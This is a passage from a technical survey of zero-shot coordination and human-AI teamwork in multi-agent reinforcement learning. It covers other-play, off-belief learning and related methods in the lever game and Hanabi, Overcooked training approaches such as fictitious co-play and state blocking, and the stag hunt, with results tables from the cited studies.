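Self-play will not choose the odd lever, because it maximises the score of agents that train together, and those agents can get 1.0. Other-play, which Hu and colleagues propose, changes what the agent maximises.

It starts from the symmetries of the game, which are relabellings of states, actions and observations that leave every probability and reward unchanged. In the lever game, all $9! = 362{,}880$ reorderings of the nine full-reward levers are symmetries. Swapping the odd lever with another is not a symmetry, because that would change the rewards.

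Let $\Phi$ be the set of symmetries, and let $\phi(\pi)$ be the policy $\pi$ after the relabelling $\phi$. Self-play maximises the expected return $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$, whereas other-play maximises

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right],$$

where every symmetry is equally likely. The agent therefore practises with a partner that has the same strategy but may have made its arbitrary choices differently. Suppose both policies pull the third lever. A random reshuffling leaves the partner on that lever only one time in nine, so the objective is 1/9. If both policies pull the odd lever, reshuffling changes nothing and the objective is 0.9.

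Hu and colleagues prove that this objective equals the score of two players who each relabel their policies at random, independently of each other. Write $\pi^i_\Phi$ for the policy of a player who draws a symmetry at the start of the game and plays the relabelled version of $\pi^i$ throughout. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi_2}\,J(\phi_1(\pi^1),\phi_1\phi_2(\pi^2)) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi_2}\,J(\phi_1(\pi^1),\phi_2(\pi^2)) = J(\pi^1_\Phi,\pi^2_\Phi).$$

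The first equality holds because relabelling both players' policies in the same way does not affect their return. The second holds because, for any fixed $\phi_1$, as $\phi_2$ runs through all the symmetries, $\phi_1\phi_2$ also takes each one exactly once, so the average stays the same.

Two designers who share no labels are in this position, since each is equally likely to end up with any relabelled version of a policy. The objective therefore accurately predicts how well a policy will do among strangers of the same kind. Hu and colleagues conclude that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other pair of learning rules that are best responses to each other scores higher.

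The method is easy to add to an existing training program. At the start of each practice game, the program draws a random relabelling for each agent and uses it to translate everything that agent sees and does. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), relabelling for only one of the two players is enough in practice, as the proof would suggest. However, the designer must know the symmetries in advance.

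### Hanabi

Hanabi is for two to five players, who see each other's cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out all the partner's cards that have it. Each hint uses one of eight shared hint tokens, and the team recovers a token by discarding or by completing a stack. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit. The score is the number of cards successfully played, up to 25, but under the usual rule it is zero if the team loses all its lives.

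Hints are scarce, so good players use each one to convey more than its literal content. Agents that train together can invent arbitrary codes for this. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

They applied other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best learning method for Hanabi, using the 120 permutations of the five colours as symmetries. They also tested a version of SAD in which the agent also learns to predict whether each of its cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown. They trained twelve agents for each method, using three random seeds for each of four network designs.

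| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners hardly differ, so no one could have predicted the cross-play failures from them. Other-play added almost 13 points to plain SAD's cross-play score, but card prediction alone added 15, and adding other-play to card prediction raised the score by another 4.4. Hu and colleagues think the prediction task helps because it encourages agents to act on what the cards and hints establish.

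Permuting the colours does not remove every private code. One of the other-play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and permuting the colours does not change that meaning. Other-play agents also tend to use ranks as signals. They hint the rank of a playable card, and the partner plays it without knowing its colour.

The same paper includes a small test with people. Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Both agents played the same 20 decks, but with different people on each deck, and the other-play agent's team scored higher on 15 decks and lower on three. People still lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent, compared with 85%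 with the self-play agent. The averages count cards played before the last life was lost, whereas the usual rule scores those games as zero. An earlier hand-written program designed for human partners had averaged about 15, roughly the same as the other-play agent.

### When other-play has several best policies

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) identifies a gap in the argument that other-play is optimal. The argument assumes that only one policy maximises the objective, or at least that all such policies are compatible. The paper's counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players score 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

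The levers are identical, so both players have to choose at random in the first round. If they fail to match, they choose at random again. If they match, both can repeat their choice, or both can switch to the other lever. Either plan works perfectly if both players follow it.

| Result of first round | Both repeat, or both switch | One repeats, one switches |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
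| No match | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| Average total | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both plans score the same under other-play, because a symmetry relabels the levers for the whole game and doesn't affect whether a player repeats or switches. If half of all training runs learn to repeat and half learn to switch, two agents from different runs average 0, the same as if they pulled levers at random in both rounds. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that incompatible optimal plans also explain part of the 8-point gap between self-play and cross-play for SAD with other-play in Hanabi, although imperfect training would be the more obvious explanation.

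Treutlein and colleagues address this by adding a tie-breaking rule that ranks the best policies without using labels. A designer trains several policies with other-play, applies the rule and keeps the highest-ranked one. In the two-round game, the rule might prefer the policy whose actions are more strongly correlated over time, which selects repeating. In their experiments, a program first rewrote each record of play so that only the pattern of repetitions remained. A neural network with fixed random weights then assigned the record a number, and each policy was ranked by its average number. With up to 32 policies to choose from, cross-play scores came close to the theoretical maximum. They also prove that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal for designers who can agree on an algorithm but share no labels.

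They regard this proof as a reason to reject how researchers had posed the problem. Designers who agree on the same random network have agreed on an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to do without. Designers could justify repeating by a preference for simple plans, but a random network offers no justification.

Sometimes the rule has no sensible policy to choose from. In another of their games, the two players can be told apart because their jobs differ slightly in the last round. After a failed first round, the best policies under other-play have one particular player switch levers while the other stays put, but nothing in the game determines which player should switch. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both to choose at random again, but other-play never learns this policy because it scores lower on the objective. They propose letting designers share general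 ideas for a learning algorithm but no code, parameters or random seeds, though they admit that the boundary between an idea and a detail is vague.

In most experiments, however, the "strangers" come from the same code with different random seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this makes other-play look better than it is. They used Yokai, a newer cooperative benchmark proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, and varied details that independent programmers might choose differently, such as the type of network and the learning-rate schedule. Eleven of their 22 versions, with eight agents each, learned to play competently. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. Different seeds of one program therefore seem a reasonable substitute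 for independently written programs here, although a single team wrote all the versions and tested only one game and one method for playing with strangers.

### Off-belief learning

Other-play removes codes that depend on symmetries but leaves others, such as using any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) instead limits what an agent may infer from its partner's actions. If a partner hints that a card is green, the agent knows from the rules alone that the card is green, so this is grounded information. The agent can also infer that the card is playable only if the two share a convention of hinting playable cards.

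An off-belief agent learns a policy $\pi_1$ on two assumptions that contradict each other. It interprets all past actions as if they came from a fixed policy $\pi_0$, and it expects all future actions to come from $\pi_1$. If $\tau^i$ is what player $i$ has seen so far, the value of the position is

$$V^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(\tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\left[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\right].$$

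Here $B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)$ is the probability of each possible full history $\tau$, including the hidden cards, given what the player has seen and assuming everyone has followed $\pi_0$. If $\pi_0$ acts at random, the player learns only a hint's literal content, because a random player would have been equally likely to give that hint whatever else the hand contained. The agent still gives useful hints, because it expects its partner to respond sensibly to the facts in them.

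A small game shows why both assumptions are needed. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair earns 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal to Bob with a lamp at no penalty, give up 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for a payoff of 1. Self-play agents use the lamp as a code and earn 10 with their training partners. In cross-play they earn 10 if they share the code and −10 if they don't. An agent that prepares only for a random partner ends the game, since showing the animal to someone who guesses at random doesn't help. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and earn 5 with one another, even when they come from different training runs.

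To train such an agent for Hanabi, the program first trains a second network to guess the player's own cards from the history of play, assuming that all past moves were random. At each step, the program draws a possible hand from these guesses, simulates the next action and the partner's reply as if that hand were real, and trains the agent on the result. The trained policy can then replace $\pi_0$ for a second level of training. A level-2 agent interprets its partner's moves as those of a level-1 agent, which shares useful facts and avoids bad moves. Conventions thus return one level at a time, and separate training runs should arrive at the same ones.

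Hu and colleagues also tested their agents with an imitator, a program trained to copy people's moves in online games:

| Method | With its own copy | With agents from other runs | With the imitator of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.80 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.61 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.00 |

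The level-1 score of 20.92 is an estimate of how well two players can do in Hanabi without conventions, and conventions add only about three points. The level-1 agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. An appendix to *Off-Belief Learning* notes that they use up hint tokens quickly and sometimes risk a life when the odds are good, because the game's designers did not intend players to rely on literal hints alone.

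The proof that every run of off-belief learning reaches the same policy applies only to games in which players take turns. In a simultaneous one-move game, off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest having the players of such a game move in turn, with the second unable to see the first's move, but this would not solve the lever game. The second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so each full-pay lever is worth 0.1 to her and the odd one 0.09. She therefore chooses among the nine full-pay levers, the first player does the same, and they earn 1/9 on average. Off-belief learning thus misses the odd lever, which other-play finds, although it does remove some private codes that other-play leaves in Hanabi.

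### Partners who are not preparing for strangers

Other-play and off-belief learning aim at zero-shot coordination, in which the partner is also preparing to play with strangers. In ad hoc teamwork, the agent has to work with whatever partners it is given, such as the existing members of a robot football team. It can usually learn about them while playing. If the lever game were repeated, for example, the agent could see which lever its partner prefers and choose the same one.

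The two problems can call for different policies even when there is only one pull. Treutlein and colleagues consider an ad hoc agent whose partners all come from self-play. Those partners never pull the odd lever, so the agent's best choice is any of the other nine, which earns 1/9 on average. An agent preparing for zero-shot coordination pulls the odd lever and would earn nothing with these partners. If a fraction $q$ of the partners are also preparing for zero-shot coordination, the odd lever earns $0.9q$ on average and each of the other nine earns $(1-q)/9$, so the odd lever is better when $q$ is above about 11%.

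In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) made this comparison in Hanabi. They collected 128 agents from nine training methods and had every pair play 2,500 games. Besides the usual cross-play score, they measured how well each method's agents did with partners from the other methods and, separately, with partners from three methods not designed for play with strangers. In their own method, Any-Play, one agent learns to play in many distinct styles while its partner learns to accommodate them all.

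| Method | Same method, other runs | Other methods | Methods not designed for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD with card prediction | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| The same with other-play | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD with card prediction and Any-Play | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Other-play improved cooperation with agents trained by the same method but made no difference with other agents. Off-belief learning ranked first in the usual test and last with agents trained by other methods. It had good results with the imitator of people, but that was a very different partner. People who play Hanabi mostly hint at useful facts, as an off-belief agent expects. Self-play agents use hints as codes, so taking them literally can be worse than ignoring them.

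Lucas and Allen note that 74 of the 104 agents they took from earlier work used SAD, so their pool of partners consisted largely of closely related agents. Any-Play scored best with outside agents, but 14.2 out of 25 is still a poor Hanabi score. They also cite an experiment by Siu and colleagues in which people strongly disliked playing with an agent that had an excellent cross-play score and preferred one that had not been optimised for cross-play.

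### Higher scores in Hanabi and a game without an odd card

A much simpler method, which needs no list of symmetries and no model of beliefs, now holds the cross-play record in Hanabi. Learning programs commonly include a small bonus for random behaviour (entropy) to keep the agent exploring. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) made this bonus several times larger than usual and, after training, had the agent always take its most probable action.

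| Players | Small bonus: same run | Small bonus: other runs | Large bonus: same run | Large bonus: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The best earlier cross-play score for two players was 24.30, from a variant of off-belief learning. Little room for improvement remains, since some decks make 25 impossible. Forkel and colleagues prove that in any common-payoff game, a large enough bonus leads exact training to the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy treats symmetrical options alike. Roughly speaking, the bonus pulls all policies towards uniform randomness, and above a certain size it leaves only one place to settle. (The proof covers an idealised learner that stores a separate entry for every situation, which is impossible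 in Hanabi.)

The one remaining policy may be bad. In a version of the cat-and-dog game where revealing the animal reduces the payoff by 8, strangers could still earn 2 by doing so. But training with a large bonus makes Bob so erratic that Alice can't count on him to name an animal he has seen, so she ends the game for 1. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents hardly learned to play.

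The method also fails in the lever game. When the partner pulls all ten levers almost equally often, a full-pay lever is worth slightly more than the odd one, so the agent favours the nine full-pay levers. Agents from different runs then have no way to agree on which of the nine to pull. A method can therefore hold the record in Hanabi and still fail in the lever game, which introduced the problem.

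Some games have no option that stands out like the odd lever. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Card Alignment Game, in which two players must privately choose the same card out of five. The cards differ only in colour and position, which other-play permutes during training. Before choosing, the players have seven steps in which people would glance at a card, notice where the other was looking and settle on one together. Other-play rules out agreements like "always take green" without replacing them, so its agents match one time in five, which is chance level. Training with a large entropy bonus did no better in cross-play.

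Benintendi and colleagues added a substitute for gaze to other-play. Each agent receives a map of what its partner's network weights most heavily in the scene, and learns to attend to the objects the partner will attend to next. Agents trained this way matched in 87% of games with their training partners and 82% with partners from other training runs. The agents choose a card during the game, so they don't need to settle on one in training.

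The comparison with plain other-play is uneven because only the new agents can see anything of what their partners are doing. But this extra information was not enough by itself. When Benintendi and colleagues kept the attention maps but left out the training that ties attention to objects, the agents did no better than chance. When they left out other-play instead, the agents matched perfectly with their training partners but only at chance with strangers, presumably because they had found another private code. The method also did best in cross-play in a foraging game where two agents must agree on which apple to collect first, scoring 0.45 against 0.23 for ordinary self-play. It needs a program that identifies the relevant objects during training and a partner that shares its attention map. Benintendi and colleagues tested it only with AI partners, so it is still unknown whether people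 could read an agent's attention or an agent could read theirs.

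## Overcooked: cooking with unfamiliar people

Overcooked is a common-payoff game in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. Both players see everything, so they don't need to hint at hidden cards as Hanabi players do. But agents trained by self-play still play badly with many new partners. Researchers have usually attributed this to differing conventions, such as which way to walk round a counter. Experiments since 2025 suggest that a good part of the problem has a more basic cause, which is that a new partner leads the agent into situations it never practised.

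### Two cooks, five kitchens

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the test bed as a simplified version of a commercial video game. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. A test game lasts 400 steps. Most later work uses the same five kitchens:

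| Kitchen | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily collide in a small space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks walk round a narrow ring and block each other if they go opposite ways |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a central counter is quicker than carrying them round it, but less obvious |

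Forced Coordination is the only kitchen where the cooks must work together. In the others, a capable agent can do much of the cooking while its partner does nothing, so a good score doesn't necessarily mean good cooperation. The score also may not show how the cooks divide the work. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that people who cooked with an AI tended to take over the deliveries and leave the onions to the AI, with no visible effect on the team's results.

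### Training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues wanted to know why self-play, which had produced strong players of competitive games, might fail in cooperative ones. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistake can only help an agent that has prepared for the best possible opponent. In a common-payoff game, a partner's mistake hurts both players. An agent may choose a plan that earns 8 points if its partner does the right thing and 1 point otherwise, but be unprepared for the second case.

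The researchers recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games per kitchen and split the recordings into two halves. They trained a network on each half to predict a person's next action. One network became a training partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for a person in tests. In most kitchens the agent practised with itself first, because agents that started with a competent human model tended to leave all the work to it.

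Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves. With the simulated person, they struggled to match a program that imitated people, while the agent trained with the human model did much better. Its advantage was smaller with real people. Sixty participants each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model came first in three kitchens and roughly tied with the best alternative in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant over both self-play (p = 0.01) and agents trained together in a small population (p < 0.01).

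That analysis left out 41 games that were incomplete or in which people were not trying to cook. Some participants seemed to be testing the agent's limits, for example by getting in its way. When Carroll and colleagues put the uncooperative games back, the lead over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06). People also learned to work around an agent's habits, which a fixed model cannot do, and this probably helped the self-play agents most.

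Many of the failures looked like clashes of convention. In Coordination Ring, a self-play agent could usually handle traffic in only one direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, it used only one of the two pots and would wait there for a soup while its human partner filled the other.

### Fictitious co-play

Recording people is slow and expensive. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) replaced the human model with a pool of artificial partners. They first trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random seed, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved each agent before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end of training, which gave them 96 partners with a range of skills.

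They then froze the pool and trained a new agent with partners drawn from it at random. The new agent learns a best response to the pool as a whole, and it has to adapt to its partners because they no longer learn. The method is called fictitious co-play, after an older technique in which competitive agents train against their own past versions.

The early versions turned out to be essential. Without them, the average number of soups delivered per game fell sharply:

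| Test partner | Trained with all three versions | Trained with final versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents from outside the pool | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The smaller pool still contained 32 independently trained agents and presumably most of their conventions, but it lacked partners that were slow, made mistakes and left tasks unfinished. This suggests that the variety of conventions was not the main source of the improvement.

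In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups overall, and people preferred this agent to every alternative, including one trained with a model of human play. It also divided its cooking almost evenly between two pots, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. Scores did not fully explain people's preferences, since they delivered about as many soups with the human-model agent as with one from a jointly trained population, but clearly preferred the former.

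Such a pool still leaves out many kinds of people, because every partner in it was learning to maximise the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. The fictitious co-play agent added onions to this person's tomatoes, which made the soup worthless.

*PopGen* (2026) tested agents with partners that did only part of the job. One partner filled the pot but never switched it on, which was a separate step in that version of the game. The self-play agent fetched a dish 22 times a game but never switched the pot on, and the fictitious co-play agent never switched it on either. An agent trained with a more deliberately varied population switched it on in some games, but the pair served fewer than one soup per game on average.

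### Making conventions clash on purpose

Separate training runs may produce 32 partners that all cook in much the same way. Rewarding them for acting differently doesn't solve this, since two cooks can take different routes to the onions and still work together perfectly. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) instead treats two conventions as different if a player following one scores badly with a player following the other. The method trains conventions one at a time, rewarding each new one for scoring high in self-play and low with earlier ones.

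An agent can satisfy this objective by cheating. Suppose it begins each game by putting a plate in an odd place. Its training partner has learned to pick the plate up, and then both cook normally. If the plate stays where it is, the agent concludes that its partner is a stranger and stops working. It therefore scores low with strangers, even though it may not have learned a new way of cooking. Sarkar and colleagues call the opening signal a handshake. Training with partners that sabotage the game this way prepares an agent poorly for playing with people, who rarely do so.

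Their remedy, mixed-play, makes the signal unreliable. Some practice games begin with a random mixture of moves from self-play and from play with an earlier convention. At a random moment, without notice, the game turns into ordinary self-play, and from then on the agent earns the normal reward. A plate left on the counter no longer proves that the partner is a stranger, so an agent that stops working will often hurt its own score. The new convention $\pi_n$ maximises

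$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*)+\beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the earlier convention most compatible with it, $J_M$ is its score after the mixed openings, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. In a small test game on a line of five squares, an agent trained without mixed-play stepped off the line in 16% of games with a stranger, for a large penalty. With mixed-play it never did.

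Sarkar and colleagues then trained a single agent to handle eight such conventions and tested it with 25 people in Coordination Ring. It averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for a version without mixed-play and 2.08 for self-play. People paired with an expert human averaged 3.25.

These games suggest that conventions alone don't explain the results. A classifier could match play to one particular convention in just under half of the situations the new agent encountered. Half of those matches were to the first convention, which ordinary self-play produces, and 20 of the 25 people followed it more than any other. If most people already played roughly as a self-play agent expects, unfamiliar conventions can hardly explain why the self-play agent did worst. However, the analysis used only the new agent's games, so people may have been adapting to it. Mixed-play also exposes agents to many more situations,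 and the study can't separate that benefit from the benefit of removing sabotage.

### Unfamiliar conventions or unfamiliar states

Carroll and colleagues had considered this rival explanation in 2019. Their human model acted more erratically than a self-play agent, so the agent trained with it encountered a wider range of states (positions of the cooks, the food and the dishes). Perhaps any erratic partner would have helped, whether or not it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely but did not rule it out.

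*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) begins with a version of the cat-and-dog game from *Off-Belief Learning* that needs no convention. Alice presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for one animal and an odd-numbered one for the other. Bob sees the lit bulb and can name the animal from whether the bulb's number is even or odd, whichever button Alice pressed. Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs for his own Alice's favourite button. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

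They then ran a similar test in the five kitchens. Ten agents played games with one another, and the program saved every tenth state. Each agent continued training by self-play, but started its practice games from the saved states, which the program refreshed during training. Agents never trained with agents from other runs, so they couldn't learn those agents' conventions by practising with them.

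| Kitchen | Usual starts: own partner | Usual starts: other runs | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The first two kitchens hardly challenged even the ordinary agents. In Forced Coordination, varied starts nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states cause most of the failures and that the original Overcooked is a poor test of coordination. Their results support this less clearly in Coordination Ring, where the cooks have two equally good directions to choose from and the gap shrank only from 118 points to 71. The saved states also came from games among the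 same agents that were later tested together, so the experiment is better evidence of what causes the failures than of how to prepare for an unknown person.

The two explanations overlap because the kitchen is fully visible. A partner's convention soon shows up in the state of the game, for example when she carries an onion anticlockwise around the ring. An agent that knows what to do from that state can follow her lead without having learned her convention. Players in the lever game can't do this because they choose only once and at the same time.

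To bring conventions back, Gessler and colleagues designed kitchens where only one cook can see the recipe and each cook sees only nearby squares. Self-play agents invent codes for the recipe, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the middle counter. With a stranger the code fails, and the agents either stall or keep delivering the wrong dish, which costs points. The table gives scores for the simpler kitchen of each type, first with an agent's own copy or training partner and then with agents from other runs:

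| How a cook can learn the recipe | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other cook pays to display it | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Successful deliveries give a signal | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| The other cook starts making it | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |

Varied starts helped a great deal in the last kitchen, where players communicate through the ingredients in the pot. In the other two kitchens, cross-play scores stayed negative. Agents trained with fictitious co-play did best there but cooked little even when paired with copies of themselves, possibly because their pool of training partners was small.

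### Many kitchens instead of many partners

If unfamiliar states are the problem, training in many kitchens might also prepare an agent for new partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* tested this with a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. The agent trained for three billion steps, always with a copy of itself. Agents that had trained in a single kitchen scored zero in 100 new ones. The many-kitchen agent did not train in the five original kitchens, but its average cross-play scores there were better than those of agents that did, including agents trained by fictitious co-play.

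Eighty people then played Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit with the agents. They scored more with the many-kitchen agent than with fictitious co-play, but less than with E3T, an agent trained in the test kitchens with a partner that sometimes acted at random. People still rated the many-kitchen agent as more adaptable and less frustrating, and it collided with them least often. An agent that readily makes way for a person will also go along with a bad plan, which may be why the many-kitchen agent was pleasant to work with but didn't score the most.

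This supports the explanation based on states, since the agent never met a second partner. It isn't decisive, because training across thousands of kitchens also makes a habit such as "always walk clockwise" less useful, and may have replaced it with more general habits that strangers share. The advantage over varied partners is also in doubt. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison, and fictitious co-play had the better cross-play score in three of the four kitchens they report in detail.

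Training can also combine the two kinds of variety. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trained an agent with many partners in many kitchens. In the five original kitchens, which were again absent from its training, the agent outscored methods that used only one kind of variety. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, people scored higher with it than with any other agent tested and found it less frustrating.

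### Partners that have to take a detour

Kang and colleagues vary the training partners without building new kitchens. Their program picks a state from earlier games and penalizes a partner for coming close to it, so the partner learns to cook another way. The main agent trains with such partners about half the time and with a copy of itself otherwise. It earns the normal reward and gets no information about which state its partner is avoiding.

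A randomly chosen state may be essential to the task, such as picking up an onion, and a partner that avoids it is useless. The program therefore estimates $\Delta V$, the expected score lost by avoiding a state, and picks that state with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta\Delta V}$. It raises $\beta$ from 0 to 1 during training, so all states are equally likely to be picked at first and essential states become less likely to be picked over time.

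| Cross-play score | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | Many kitchens | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

When Kang and colleagues removed the detouring partners, the score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38. They also tested the agents with 40 people. State blocking gave the highest scores in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery, and people rated it the smoothest to work with.

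Scores from different papers are not comparable, even for methods with the same name. Self-play agents from different runs averaged 10 points in Forced Coordination here and 138 in the experiments by Gessler and colleagues. Kang and colleagues also tuned their method separately for each environment, which may have widened its lead.

State blocking helps with conventions too. In another test, four agents start in the middle of a grid and have to reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their training partners and 77 with strangers. With strangers, fictitious co-play scored 236 and state blocking scored 957.

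### When the partner is out of sight

A household robot usually can't see the whole kitchen. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) limited each cook's view to nearby squares, a seven-by-seven area in a burrito kitchen and a five-by-five area in Counter Circuit. Once the partner leaves this area, the agent has to guess where the partner is and whether they have gone for a plate or more ingredients.

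Their agent keeps a separate memory for its guesses about its partner. From what it has seen so far, it predicts the partner's current and future location, next few actions and longer-term habits. During training, the program corrects these predictions using the partner's true positions and actions, but in play the agent has only its own view.

The limited view also makes it harder to create varied training partners. Yang and colleagues generate partners with a network that learns from recorded games, but different styles of play look alike when most of the action happens outside a cook's view. They therefore trained one network on the combined views of both cooks, then taught a second network to draw the same distinctions from a single view.

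In an open burrito kitchen, an existing method that uses generated partners scored 163 with new partners. The improved generator raised this to 182, and adding the predictions raised it to 249. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the full method scored 126, compared with 77 for the best alternative, but in a kitchen where the cooks must work together, its lead was within the margin of error. The full method also came first in Counter Circuit and in a mining task from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. Switching off the predictions in the trained agent hurt performance most with partners who spent the most time out of view.

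Sixty-six people then each played with this agent and two others that had trained with generated partners but made no such predictions. They scored highest with the predicting agent and most often ranked it the easiest to work with.

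## Stag hunt and Bach or Stravinsky: coordinating under risk or with different preferences

Unlike the cooks in Overcooked, players in the stag hunt and Bach or Stravinsky can receive different payoffs. In the stag hunt, both players want the same outcome, but a player who tries for it alone gets nothing. In Bach or Stravinsky, they disagree about where to meet.

### The stag hunt as a question of trust

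The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters are tracking a stag when a hare runs past. They can catch the stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. For two hunters, the payoffs might be:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag earns $4p$ on average and hunting hare earns 3, so stag is better only if $p$ is above 3/4. The game has an equilibrium where both players hunt stag and another where both hunt hare. In a third, each hunts stag with probability 3/4, but learning agents rarely stay there, because even a slight change in one player's probability gives the other a reason to move away from 3/4 too.

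Joint stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which means it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Joint hare is the risk-dominant one. In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the best response to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 3. If a hare were worth only 1, the threshold would fall to 1/4, and joint stag would be risk-dominant as well.

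Two strangers who know these payoffs don't need an arbitrary convention, since both can see that hunting stag together is best. But each should hunt stag only if she is more than 75% sure that the other will. Even a hunter who believes her partner wants to hunt stag may choose hare because she suspects that the partner doubts that she will. Agents that train together settle these doubts through experience, but the doubts return when an agent meets a new partner.

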